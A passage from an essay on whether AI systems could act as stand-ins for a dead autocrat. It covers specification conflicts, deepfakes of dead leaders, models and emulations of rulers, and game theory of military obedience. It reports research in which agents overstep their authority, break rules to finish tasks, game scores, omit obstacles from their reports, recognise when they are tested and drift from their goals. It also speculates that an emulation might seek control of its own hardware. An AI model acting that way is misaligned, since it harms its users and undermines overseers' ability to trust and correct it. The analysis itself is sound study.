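These experiments combined different models, and weak members can lower a panel's accuracy. Five copies of one system would avoid that problem because they would be equally good, but they would probably share even more of their errors because they had the same training. Giving the copies different briefings helps when the presentation causes the mistake, for instance if a copy gives bread riots too much weight because it read about them before the treasury's accounts. It doesn't correct a misreading of the ruler that every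 copy learned in training.

### Cases the ruler did not settle

In the drought, the ruler's wish for cheap bread conflicts with his ban on foreign loans. If he ranked cheap bread above the ban, the system can allow the loan. But a strict ranking would also let the state borrow any sum to take a penny off a loaf, which he surely did not intend. The system has to infer from his sample rulings how much borrowing he would have accepted for cheaper bread.

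AI companies have the same difficulty with their own specifications. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 leading models on more than 300,000 generated requests that force a choice between two values, such as following an instruction and protecting a business. Most of the models differed substantially on more than 70,000 of these requests.

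They then had three AI judges check the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. Where the models disagreed most, the judges found fault with all five answers 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. In some of these cases, principles in the specification contradicted each other. Any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time, often because they interpreted the wording differently. The requests were designed to be difficult, which exaggerates the problem, but a disputed succession would also produce difficult cases.

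A living ruler can settle contradictions in the instructions if somebody finds them in time. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) describes how engineers can check whether a specification prescribes incompatible behaviour before they train any model on it. The check would presumably be worse at catching conflicts that depend on events nobody has imagined.

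The instructions will not cover some situations. Suppose a foreign mining company offers to pay now for the next ten years of copper. The ruler never discussed such a deal, and it is unclear whether it counts as borrowing. The system can at least give an answer, whereas Eddy's by-law on filling board vacancies, read literally, left her directors stuck. But nobody can check the answer with the ruler, and an official who dislikes it can call it a guess, with some justification.

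His goals may also become obsolete. Perhaps he banned foreign loans because the only lender was a hostile neighbour, and thirty years later the neighbour is an ally. A system that follows his words will keep enforcing the ban after it has lost its purpose, while one that follows his reasons may drop it, and officials will then find it hard to tell whether the system has interpreted him faithfully or drifted from his intent. Finnveden and colleagues raise this problem and conclude that the answer depends on the goal. The ruler could put expiry dates on his rules or let someone amend them, but the reformers used the amendment procedure in Franco's laws to abolish those laws.

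The most serious weakness is probably the briefing. A fresh copy has no information about events after the ruler approved it. If he has been dead for twenty years, somebody has to supply twenty years of history before it can judge a case. A finance minister who wants the loan can understate the treasury's reserves, or leave out that the army has grain in store. Five differently worded summaries are no protection if they all use his figures. A system that runs continuously can gather more of its own information, but it may drift. Resetting it reduces drift but makes it more dependent on whoever briefs it.

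*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) provides some evidence that a briefing can mislead even a model that resists direct pressure. Researchers told agents to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits in a trading simulation. Recent models mostly kept to that goal when the researchers pushed them towards another, but they often strayed and failed to correct course when given the record of a weaker agent that had strayed. A fresh copy of a ruler's system that read its predecessors' rulings might pick up their errors in the same way. Insiders might also tamper with the system itself.

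### How well current models follow written rules

Current models fall short of the AGI that Finnveden and colleagues assume, but their behaviour gives some idea of how reliably a system would apply a ruler's instructions. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models against the company's own specification. They wrote 596 short conversations covering 225 of its clauses and had another model grade each response from 1 to 7, counting only 6 and 7 as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time and GPT-5 Thinking 89%, but the later GPT-5.4 Thinking complied 87% of the time. The conversations were simple and everyday, and included no long tasks or attempts to trick the model.

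*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* describes an audit that used tougher questioning yet found lower failure rates. The audit split Anthropic's specification into 205 testable rules and OpenAI's into 197, then used an AI auditor to press models to break them over several turns of conversation. On Anthropic's rules, the violation rate fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6. On OpenAI's, it fell from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2.

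The two tests are hard to compare because they define failure differently. A response that scores 5 out of 7 fails Guo and Wolfe's test, while the audit counted only violations that a second check confirmed. The auditors also could not rule out that newer models behave better partly because they recognise when they are being tested. This would be a particular problem for a ruler, who can test the system only while he is alive, because his death would be an easy sign that testing had ended.

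Which cases the system gets wrong matters more than its average failure rate, and the audit's remaining failures included irreversible actions by models working as agents. At face value, a rate of 2% would still compare well with past human interpreters such as Kim Jong Il and Zhu Di, who bent their fathers' wishes whenever it suited them.

Agents are also less dependable over long tasks. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) followed agents through more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words). All drifted further from their original goal when the task required them to adapt over a long period and their surroundings pushed them towards a different one. The later finding that recent models mostly resist such pressure suggests that agents have improved in this respect.

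Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, studied a situation closer to a dead ruler's, in which the person who set the task has gone away. They built seven simulated organisations, with staff directories, documents and chat, and wrote 97 scenarios in which an agent could not fully complete its task without breaking a rule. In one version of each scenario the user stated the rule in the instructions, and in another the agent had to find it in an internal document. Some runs also told the agent to keep going until it had finished and sent it up to six automatic reminders if it stopped early. The researchers ran 12 openly available models 13,968 times in all, and these were the average rates at which agents broke the rule:

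| | Given the task only | Also pressed to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Rule in an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

Agents that broke a rule had rarely overlooked it. In 98.3% of violations under pressure to finish, the document's rule had appeared on screen before the agent used any work tool. In a sample that an AI judge reviewed, 89% of the agents that broke a document's rule had first written it down. Agents most often got around a rule by using an emergency procedure when its conditions had not been met. Zhu Di did roughly the same with his father's rule about treacherous ministers.

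The scenarios offered no honest way to finish the task, so models should break rules less often in ordinary work. Under pressure to finish, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of the rules it found in documents, while gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%. A ruler should therefore put his directives in the system's main instructions, because a model may read them in an archive and then override them to complete an official's task.

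Performance targets have a similar effect. Li (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tested 12 models in 40 scenarios that rewarded results. The share of runs in which a model broke ethical, legal or safety limits ranged from 0.0% to 62.8%, and for most models it was at least a quarter. A ruler who told his system to keep bread cheap would be giving it this kind of target.

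Some of the newest models do much better. In tests by the security company Gray Swan, reported in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, GPT-6.2 Astra got round the rules to raise its score 0.8% of the time, compared with 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But OpenAI found, as quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor and was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". Finnveden and colleagues assumed a solution to alignment, which does not yet exist.

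Agents also exceed their authority when the job doesn't require it. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks from 44 real incidents, such as one in which an agent deleted emails when its user had asked only for suggestions. Each task could be finished within the agent's authority. Four models, under various settings, exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and giving them more time to reason made almost no difference. Each run covered a single task and had a limit, so the results do not show what would happen over months.

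In these tests, agents could ask a simulated user questions. Those that did so before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. Consultation may not have caused the whole difference, since models that ask first may be more careful in general. But a system applying a dead ruler's directives could consult only the officials who survived him, and they might prefer different instructions from the ones he left.

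## Copying a ruler: language models and brain emulation

A ruler who doubts that written directives can cover every case might try to leave a copy of himself to answer questions he didn't foresee. The simplest copy is a likeness, a synthetic voice or face that speaks words somebody else has written. A ruler model is an AI system trained or prompted to answer new questions as he would. A whole-brain emulation, which nobody has yet built for a human, would be a computer simulation of his brain detailed enough to reproduce his thought and behaviour.

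Making a likeness of a ruler requires only recordings of him, and most autocracies have plenty of those. Its makers can test it by asking people who knew him whether they can tell it from genuine footage. Passing that test would show that the likeness looks and sounds right, but would be no evidence that he would have agreed with its words.

### Dead leaders on the campaign trail

Political parties already use likenesses of dead leaders. Suharto ruled Indonesia for 32 years until his fall in 1998 and died in 2008. In January 2024 Golkar, the party that had supported his rule, made a video in which he appeared to introduce himself as Indonesia's second president and ask people to vote for the party's candidates. The makers used AI to clone his face and voice, according to a CNN report carried by ABC 17 News. Golkar's deputy chairman, Erwin Aksa, posted the video and said it was meant to remind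 people how important their votes were. It drew more than 4.7 million views, according to DailyAI's *Indonesian dictator resurrected by AI for election propaganda* (2024).

Golkar was backing Prabowo Subianto for president. Prabowo had been a general under Suharto and was once his son-in-law. He won the election the following month, though it is hard to say whether the video helped. BenarNews' *Fake Suharto video fuels debate on AI use in Indonesian election campaign* reports that some activists asked the election commission to regulate AI in campaigns.

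A party in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu went further and used an AI avatar of its dead leader to endorse his heir. M. Karunanidhi led the party, the DMK, for decades until he died in 2018. His son M.K. Stalin succeeded him and was the state's chief minister by 2024. On 21 January that year, the avatar told the party's youth conference that the national government was "robbing the state" of its share of funds, according to The Nation Thailand's *Deepfake videos and images grow ahead of Indian polls, stirring unease* (2024). A month later, it gave an eight-minute speech at a book launch, congratulating the author and praising Stalin's leadership. This was Karunanidhi's third AI appearance in six months, according to an Al Jazeera report in the AI Incident Database.

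In September 2024, the DMK celebrated its 75th anniversary with a one-minute video of its late leader Karunanidhi sitting in the front row beside his son, Stalin, according to The Hindu's *Augmented reality, AI bring late Karunanidhi alive on stage*. South First's *Election, AI strategists and borrowed charisma* reports that Karunanidhi's AI likeness assured voters at the anniversary that Stalin was his true successor. The official account of the rival AIADMK shared an AI audio clip in which the party's late leader, J. Jayalalithaa, endorsed its candidates, Index on Censorship reports.

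The low price of these videos was part of their appeal. In Qantara's *Ghost in the machine*, the maker of one Karunanidhi video told the news agency AFP that charismatic dead speakers attract attention and that it is hard to draw a crowd to a rally.

These parties were competing in elections, and their audiences knew that the speakers were dead. Faking a ruler whom the public believes to be alive is a different use. But the endorsement of Stalin resembles Kim Jong Il's reports of his father's last wishes, since the heir's side supplied the words in both cases. Stalin already controlled the party and the state government, so his succession did not depend on the video. In a disputed succession, each claimant could produce a video of the dead ruler naming him as heir. Ordinary people can also make videos of dead rulers. After OpenAI released its Sora app in 2025, users made clips of Saddam Hussein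 walking into a wrestling ring with a gun, according to an AFP report in Vanguard. OpenAI now lets estates ask it to block the likenesses of people who died recently, but other companies may not.

### Models that answer new questions

A model of a ruler needs evidence of how he thought, such as his writings, interviews, meeting minutes, and past decisions with his reasons for them. Its engineers can test it by holding back some of his real answers and checking how often the model gives the same ones.

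In May 2024, the Financial Times reported that a research institute under China's internet regulator had trained a language model on Xi Jinping Thought, the official doctrine of the country's leader, and other official material. The system could answer questions, write reports and translate. It was a reference tool, not an imitation of Xi. A model trained on party-approved texts should be good at repeating the official line, but it would have little basis for predicting what Xi would do in cases the line doesn't cover.

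Studies of ordinary people provide better evidence of how well models predict individuals. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used an AI interviewer to question 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. A language model then answered surveys in each person's place. In the study's early version, the model matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, 85% as often as the people themselves did when they retook it two weeks later. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) objected that the data were not public and that outsiders could not tell how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions.

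Park and colleagues have since revised the study, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and removing questions that overlapped substantially with the interviews. In the new version, guessing at random matched a person's answer 35% of the time, and always choosing the sample's most common answer matched it 59.3% of the time. A model given only a person's demographic details, such as age, sex and politics, scored 60.4%, and one also given the interview and other survey answers scored 72.8%. People matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time.

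Dividing 72.8 by 79.5 gives a relative accuracy of 92%, which makes the copy seem closer than it is. Guessing the most common answer scores 75% on the same scale without using any information about the person.

The extra information did not help predict participants' choices about real money. In five economic games, including one where a player decides how much money to share with someone else, the model's predictions were no better than using the whole sample's average choice as the prediction. The predicted choices were also closer than the actual ones to the choice that would earn the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may record how people see themselves and what they say they value, but not how they behave when money or reputation is at stake.

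Peng and colleagues ran a harder test. They built "digital twins", language models given one person's answers to more than 500 questions, and invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The studies covered topics such as politics, privacy and job choices, and 1,784 people took part. For outcomes with a fixed scale, accuracy was:

accuracy = 1 − (average gap between person and twin) / (range of the scale)

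A twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 therefore scores 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748. Models given only 14 demographic facts about the person scored 0.746, a difference that could be due to chance, and models given no information about the person scored 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629, so the twins' accuracy of about 75% was only about 12 percentage points better than guessing.

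Peng and colleagues also measured correlation, which shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same. The personal data improved this measure, but the average correlation was still only 0.20. Squaring that suggests the twins accounted for roughly 4% of the differences between people on a typical question.

| | Demographics only | Detailed personal data | Same person two weeks later |
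|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues: survey answers matched | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Park and colleagues: average error in money games (0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Peng and colleagues: accuracy in new studies | 0.746 | 0.748 | not given |
| Peng and colleagues: correlation in new studies | 0.145 | 0.197 | not given |

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could infer people's personality scores from their writing, and came to a similar conclusion. Models could keep their average error low by predicting scores close to what is typical of the population. Only some models captured individuals convincingly, and only for some traits.

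The studies found different benefits from personal data. Park and colleagues used a newer model and long interviews, which may partly explain their better results. But they also surveyed participants about the kinds of attitudes and circumstances they had just described, while Peng and colleagues put people in new situations. Personal data also stopped helping in Park's study when participants faced something unlike an interview. A regime would most need a model of its ruler in new situations, where the evidence for such models is weakest.

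### From a survey to a crisis

A model's agreement with a person's survey answers gives little evidence about how well it would handle a crisis such as a mutiny. Surveys offer a fixed list of answers, but a ruler facing a mutiny has to think of the options himself, often on the basis of false reports from frightened people. He may also act against views he has expressed for years.

Decisions in a crisis also depend on one another. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of matching the ruler's choice on each decision, and its errors are independent. Its chance of matching him on ten decisions in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An early mistake may also lead it into a situation he would have avoided, where his past behaviour is a poorer guide.

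Rulers are probably harder to copy than the people in these studies, because much of what they leave behind was written to persuade. In February 1957, Mao Zedong gave a speech encouraging people to criticise how the Communist Party governed. The criticism went further than the party wanted, and by the time the *People's Daily* printed the speech in June, a campaign against the critics was under way. The printed text added tests for acceptable criticism, such as whether it supported socialism and the party's leadership. A model trained on this version would learn that Mao had set those limits from the start. Training it on the speech as he gave it would produce a more tolerant Mao, but historians still disagree about whether he meant what he said.

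Few rulers leave a candid record of their private reasoning. Saddam Hussein was an exception. He taped many of his meetings, and American forces captured the recordings after the 2003 invasion. Most rulers have good reason to avoid such records. A ruler who sat for long interviews to train a model of himself would have to say whom he distrusted and what would make him back down. Anyone who obtained the model could use it to predict his decisions while he was alive, so he might well lie to the interviewer.

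Collecting more material about a ruler may not make the copy much more accurate. When Park and colleagues deleted 80% of each interview, their interview-based model still matched 67.1% of participants' survey answers, down from 69.4%. Training a smaller model on other participants' answers to the same questions helped more, reaching 75.2% when combined with the interviews and surveys. Nobody can do this for a ruler, because there aren't a thousand comparable rulers to learn from.

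A ruler's views also change over time, so someone has to choose which version of him to copy. A man who took power at 35 as a revolutionary may be cautious at 75, or ill and suspicious. He might want the model to reflect his latest opinions, while a minister who wants reform might prefer his earlier ones. If the ruler dies without choosing, his survivors will probably pick the version that suits them.

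The best test would probably be to run the model alongside the living ruler. His staff could record its answer to each question before he decided, then compare it with his decision. Testing it on his old decisions would be less informative, because the underlying language model's training data may include accounts of them. But even a year of good results would mostly cover routine business, and the model would be needed most in conditions that arise only after his death.

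### Scanning a brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a language model trained on someone's diary to explain how a simulation differs from an emulation. It defines a simulation as matching what a system does without necessarily reproducing its internal processes, while an emulation gets the same results by reproducing those processes at a chosen level of detail. If someone asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the language model will probably invent one, whereas a true emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none. By this definition, a language model trained to imitate a ruler is a simulation, even if it sounds just like him.

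To emulate a brain, researchers would first record how its neurons fire while the person is alive, because a map of the connections does not show how the cells behave. After the person dies, technicians preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image them, usually with electron microscopes. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons. Modellers then write equations for how each neuron responds to incoming signals, adjust them to fit the recordings, and connect the simulated brain to a real or virtual body.

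This kind of scan is done after death, so nobody could compare the finished emulation with the living ruler. His old colleagues could ask it about their private conversations with him, which would test its memory but not its judgement. An assassin's bomb or a plane crash might also destroy his brain and make a scan impossible.

*ApproxBrain* (2026) describes the wiring maps of the adult fruit fly's central nervous system as effectively complete. A fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, and a human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. The largest piece of human brain that Zanichelli and colleagues list as mapped in this detail is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. People had fully checked 104 neurons among its roughly 16,000 identified cells.

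Supercomputers can already run models with as many neurons as a human brain. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They derived the wiring from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which cannot show individual synapses, so the model does not reproduce any real person's wiring. An earlier model from Fudan University ran at 1/120th of normal speed, according to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. At that speed, simulating one hour of brain activity would take five days.

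Even a complete wiring map may not be enough to emulate a brain faithfully. Zanichelli and colleagues say it is still unresolved which biological details are needed, and most current models leave out the chemicals that adjust how whole groups of neurons respond. No team has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once while distinguishing each cell's individual signals. In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems claimed the first full emulation of a fruit fly's brain in a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the published brain model was based on work from 2024, and that the company had not released the new part, which connected the brain to the body.

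The cost of mapping brains is falling quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of reconstructing one neuron at about $16,500 for the first worm connectome and $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Asimov Press estimates that newer methods could map a mouse's 70 million neurons for $100 million, and at that price per neuron a human brain would cost about $120 billion. Human neurons are larger and harder to trace, so the real cost would probably be higher, but a rich state might still be able to afford it. Storing the images of a human brain would take at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

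Some projects use the term "digital twin" for something less ambitious than emulation. Stanford University plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The scans are non-invasive and cannot pick out single neurons. A living ruler could have similar scans, which might make a model of that ruler somewhat more accurate.

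### When experts expect a human emulation

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists in 2024 for *What are memories made of?* (2025). The median respondent expected the first emulation of a tiny worm around 2045, of a mouse around 2065 and of a human around 2125. Respondents put the chance that a well-preserved brain holds enough information for an emulation at about 40%. Their estimates of the chance that such a brain would retain memories that someone could in theory decode clustered near 75% and 10%. Only 7% to 12% of the scientists invited took part, and those interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply.

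People who work on emulation tend to expect it sooner. The Asimov Press essay, whose author also worked on the 2025 report, predicts that a human brain will probably run on a computer within the next few decades. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a research roadmap, sets a twenty-year horizon for a working digital twin of the human brain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes to the philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom an estimate of a 50% chance by 2064. Advanced AI could speed up the research, and the 2024 survey may not have allowed enough for that. But the survey's respondents have less reason to be optimistic than the field's promoters, and the split over memory suggests that the disagreement is about basic science as well as money.

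A ruler could have his brain preserved in the hope that it can be emulated later. There is some evidence that long-term memory and personality do not depend on constant brain activity. In some operations, surgeons cool patients so deeply that electrical activity in the brain stops, and *Structural brain preservation* reports that their memories and personalities survive largely intact. But if emulation arrives decades after the ruler's death, it cannot help his regime through the succession, because other people will have been governing in the meantime.

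### A copy with interests of its own

An emulation faithful enough to be useful would keep the traits that made the man a ruler, including his desire for power. The Forethought essay on lock-in notes that designers might build AI systems to pursue an assigned goal single-mindedly, whereas people nearly always have other desires, such as survival and status. An emulation would inherit those desires. It might ask to return to office or to control the computers it ran on. It might also feel entitled to change the instructions he had left, as he did when he was alive.

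North Korea made Kim Il Sung Eternal President after his death, partly because he could no longer exercise power. An emulation of Kim could have asked for his power back and contradicted his son's account of his wishes. Officials who owed their posts to the son would then have had to choose between the two, so the emulation would have started a new succession dispute. Copying could make this worse, because two emulations made from the same scan would begin to differ as soon as they learned different things, and each would have an equally good claim to be the founder.

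Resetting the emulation before each consultation would prevent it from forming new plans over the years, but it would still have all the plans it started with. If emulations are conscious, which nobody knows, switching them off might also wrong them.

A model of a ruler could cause some of the same trouble without being conscious or wanting anything. Suppose an official tells it that the deputy has taken the ruler's place and asks what to do. If the model predicts the ruler accurately, it may output an instruction to arrest the deputy.

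## Whether elites and security forces would obey an AI stand-in

An AI stand-in is any AI system whose outputs people treat as the decisions of a dead or absent ruler, whether those outputs come from stored directives or from a model of the ruler. If it orders the arrest of the ruler's deputy, the order has no effect unless somebody with armed men carries it out. The commander of the palace guard may care whether the dead ruler would have wanted the arrest, but he probably cares more about what the other commanders will do. If they obey the system, the deputy will lose power and the guard commander will be in trouble if he hesitated, but if he makes the arrest and they ignore the system, he will have arrested the next ruler.

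### A commander's calculation

Suppose that obeying the stand-in pays a commander 2 if the regime holds, because he keeps his post and gets a bonus, and costs him 8 if it falls, because the winners jail him. Standing aside pays 0 either way. If p is his estimate of the chance that the regime holds, obeying is worth:

2p − 8(1 − p)

This is positive only when p is above 80%. The numbers are invented, but the imbalance between them is realistic, because an officer may gain little by backing the winning side and can lose his life by backing the other.

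The regime and its rivals can both change the payoffs. Let G be what the commander gains by obeying if the regime holds, L what he loses by obeying if it falls, and K the punishment for standing aside if it holds. He obeys if p is greater than:

L / (L + G + K)

| | He obeys if he thinks survival is more likely than |
|---|---|
| Original example | 80% |
| The regime doubles the reward to 4 | 67% |
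| The regime punishes those who stood aside, at a cost to them of 6 | 50% |
| Rivals promise to be lenient, which cuts his loss from 8 to 3 | 60% |
| Rivals promise 4 to anyone who stands aside, payable if they win | 86% |

Obeying the regime is safer if its rivals would be lenient toward officers who obeyed, so a rival may prefer to look fearsome. *When Coups Win* (Capozza 2026) models coups as a coordination problem among elites and concludes that a reputation for savagery helps plotters only until officers fear the future junta too much to join it. It also argues that terror protects a regime when selective but topples it when indiscriminate. One reason, according to the formula, is that if the regime purges loyal and disloyal officers alike, the commander's punishment no longer depends on what he does, so his threshold returns to 80%.

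In Capozza's model, officers who would rather wait have reason to pick a side early, because the winners purge the losers. The payoff of zero for standing aside is therefore probably too high.

The commander's estimate of p depends mostly on his colleagues. Suppose ten commanders have equal forces, and the regime holds if six obey. A commander who obeys needs at least five of the other nine to do the same. If he thinks each of them is 75% likely to obey, independently of the rest, the chance that at least five will is 95%, so he obeys. If he thinks each is 55% likely, the chance is 62%, and he stands aside. He switches from standing aside to obeying when he thinks each is about 63% likely to obey. The other nine are making the same estimate about him, so either general obedience or general refusal can sustain itself once the commanders expect it.

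Public signals change what each commander expects the others to do. If all ten commanders salute the stand-in on live television, each has evidence that the other nine will obey and knows that they have seen it too. The same pledge made in ten private messages would change their expectations much less.

Singh argues in *Seizing Power* that military coups work in much this way. The book draws on 300 hours of interviews with participants and data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. Officers want to be on the winning side, so plotters try to convince them that the coup has already succeeded. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. It would explain why plotters rush to capture radio stations and why most coups kill few people. It may also explain why the Soviet coup of August 1991 failed even though the most senior officers supported it.

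The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* objects that Singh's theory puts too much weight on broadcasts. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters took over the state broadcaster and still lost. In Ghana in 1967, by Singh's account, the plotters spread enough confusion to discourage senior officers from resisting, but loyal middle-ranking officers arrested the plotters. A broadcast probably works best when it comes from someone officers already expect their colleagues to follow, and a new AI system would have trouble meeting that condition.

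After most rulers' natural deaths, commanders have some reason to expect the regime to survive. 87% of regimes were still in place the following year, above the 80% that the hypothetical commander requires. The figure for highly personalised dictatorships was 78%, just below that threshold. Both figures come from cases with human successors, so they may not apply to an AI stand-in.

### What a stand-in could offer

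When several outcomes could each sustain themselves, people often settle on the one that stands out, which game theorists call a focal point. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) derives a ruler's power partly from this effect, since people obey him because they expect others to. An AI stand-in that the ruler had publicly named as arbiter might become the focal point when no person does. Suppose the army, the security service and the party each have a candidate, and each fears the others' candidates more than it wants its own. All three might accept a ruling from a system that has no relatives to promote or grudges to act on, even if they thought its choice mediocre, to avoid a fight. The system would add little where the elites already have a plausible deputy, as Uzbekistan's elites did in 2016.

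Myerson also explains why elites find a ruler's promises hard to believe. In his model, a leader recruits captains to fight off challengers and pays them from the state's income. Once he has won, he is tempted to keep the money, and captains who expect to be cheated won't fight for him. Even if they trust him to pay, the least that a captain will accept per year is:

y = c(r + λ) / p

Here c is the cost to the captain of fighting one battle, r is the rate at which he discounts future pay, λ is the average number of challenges per year, and p is now the leader's chance of winning a battle. Suppose a battle costs the captain 10, he discounts future pay at 5% a year, and a challenger appears every five years on average. He will want to be paid 5 a year if the leader has an even chance of winning each battle, but only about 3.1 if the chance is 80%. If captains expect a stand-in to lose its battles,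 it would have to pay them more, possibly more than the state can afford.

Myerson's remedy is a court where the leader gathers his supporters, so that if he cheats one of them, the others find out and can all desert him. The leader benefits from giving them this power because it makes his promises believable, which lets him recruit a larger force.

An AI stand-in's promises might be believable for a different reason. Its engineers could set it to pay the same people the same sums for twenty years, and it need not want the money for itself. It could also show every payment to every captain, so that news of cheating would spread, as it does through a court. A captain who trusted the system to keep him on would have less reason to desert while the old ruler was dying.

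A promise that an AI stand-in will keep rewarding supporters after the ruler dies would depend on whoever can rewrite its instructions and on treasury officials releasing the money. Officers can judge a ruler by how he treated earlier supporters, but a new system has no track record. The ruler could give it one by letting it run pay and promotions for several years before he dies, but he would have to give up some control over patronage, which is one of the main ways he keeps people loyal.

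A stand-in could also monitor rivals by searching phone records, bank transfers and troop movements for signs of a plot. This could help the regime punish officers who stood aside and spare those who obeyed. In the example, such punishment lowered the threshold from 80% to 50%. But police officers would have to make the arrests, and they face the same choice as the commanders. Monitoring can backfire too. If the system shows that only four of the ten commanders have acknowledged its orders, anyone who sees this has good reason to desert.

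### Why commanders might refuse

A ruler builds a personal following over decades. He promotes officers while they are young, remembers what they did for him, and often knows something that could ruin them. An AI stand-in could be given the ruler's files, but no officer would owe his career to it. Kim Jong Il already commanded the army when he invoked his father's last wishes, so his case doesn't show that soldiers will obey a dead man.

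An officer who doesn't want to arrest the deputy could also call the system's order a forgery, and he would sound reasonable because convincing fakes are now easy to make. The regime could add a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The signature would show that the right key was used, but not who used it or whether somebody had fed the system false reports. A commander who doubts an order from a living ruler can at least ask for a meeting.

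Any faction that loses a ruling gains by claiming that the system is broken. If the system chooses the army's candidate, the security service can accept defeat or blame a software fault. Blaming the software carries little political risk because it doesn't insult the dead ruler. The service can even claim to be defending him from a machine that misrepresents his wishes, much as Zhu Di claimed to be rescuing the emperor from his ministers. These systems do make mistakes, so the accusation will sometimes be true.

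The factions could agree in advance to accept whatever the system decides, but the losing faction would have to keep that agreement after learning it had lost. A commander who foresees a dispute over the decision will lower his estimate of p before the system decides anything. He may believe the system works perfectly and still stand aside, because he expects others to say it doesn't.

### Experiments on obeying machines

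Nobody appears to have tested whether soldiers would follow an AI system during a succession crisis. The closest evidence, from laboratories and workplaces, suggests that people will often obey a machine, though usually somewhat less readily than they obey a person.

*Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) adapted Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments, in which a researcher told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. One group took orders from a human and the other from a humanoid robot. According to Science in Poland, two people in each group withdrew, all of them late in the procedure. With so few refusals, the experiment could not have detected a moderate difference between obedience to the robot and obedience to the human.

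Another experiment, at Poland's SWPS University, did find a difference: 63% of participants obeyed a robot in authority, compared with 75% who obeyed a human, and people worked more slowly and less effectively under the robot. A gap of 12 percentage points could matter a great deal to a regime that needs at least six of ten commanders to obey. If each decided independently, the chance of getting those six would be 92% when each had a 75% chance of obeying, but 71% when each had a 63% chance. Rates from a laboratory task are weak evidence of how often generals would obey, so this calculation only illustrates how a modest drop in each commander's obedience can cause a larger drop in the chance that enough of them obey.

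People may be especially unwilling to accept punishment from a machine. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) cites an experiment by Jois and Wagner in which people were less likely to comply with punishments that a robot administered. This is a problem for a stand-in, because many of its orders in a crisis would be to arrest or dismiss people. The paper also reports mixed results from earlier work on whether a robot's authority matters. In one experiment, people who worked with both a human and a robot were influenced more by whichever had authority, which suggests a ruler could give a machine some authority by appointing it.

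In *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors*, Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024) found that people followed ethical advice less when it came from an AI supervisor, because they worried less about how it would judge them. They complied more when the AI seemed more human. A stand-in with the ruler's face and voice might therefore be obeyed more than one that only sent text. A commander who knew that the system reported to the secret police would also worry more about its judgement than these participants did.

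Milgram's experiments help to show which conditions affect obedience. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions with 740 participants, of whom 43.6% continued to the maximum shock. The eight factors that affected obedience included the legitimacy and consistency of the person giving orders, how firmly he gave them, how far away he was, and whether other people pressed the participant to disobey. An AI stand-in could be firm and consistent, but commanders would probably receive its orders at a distance and disagree about its legitimacy, and some would urge the others to refuse.

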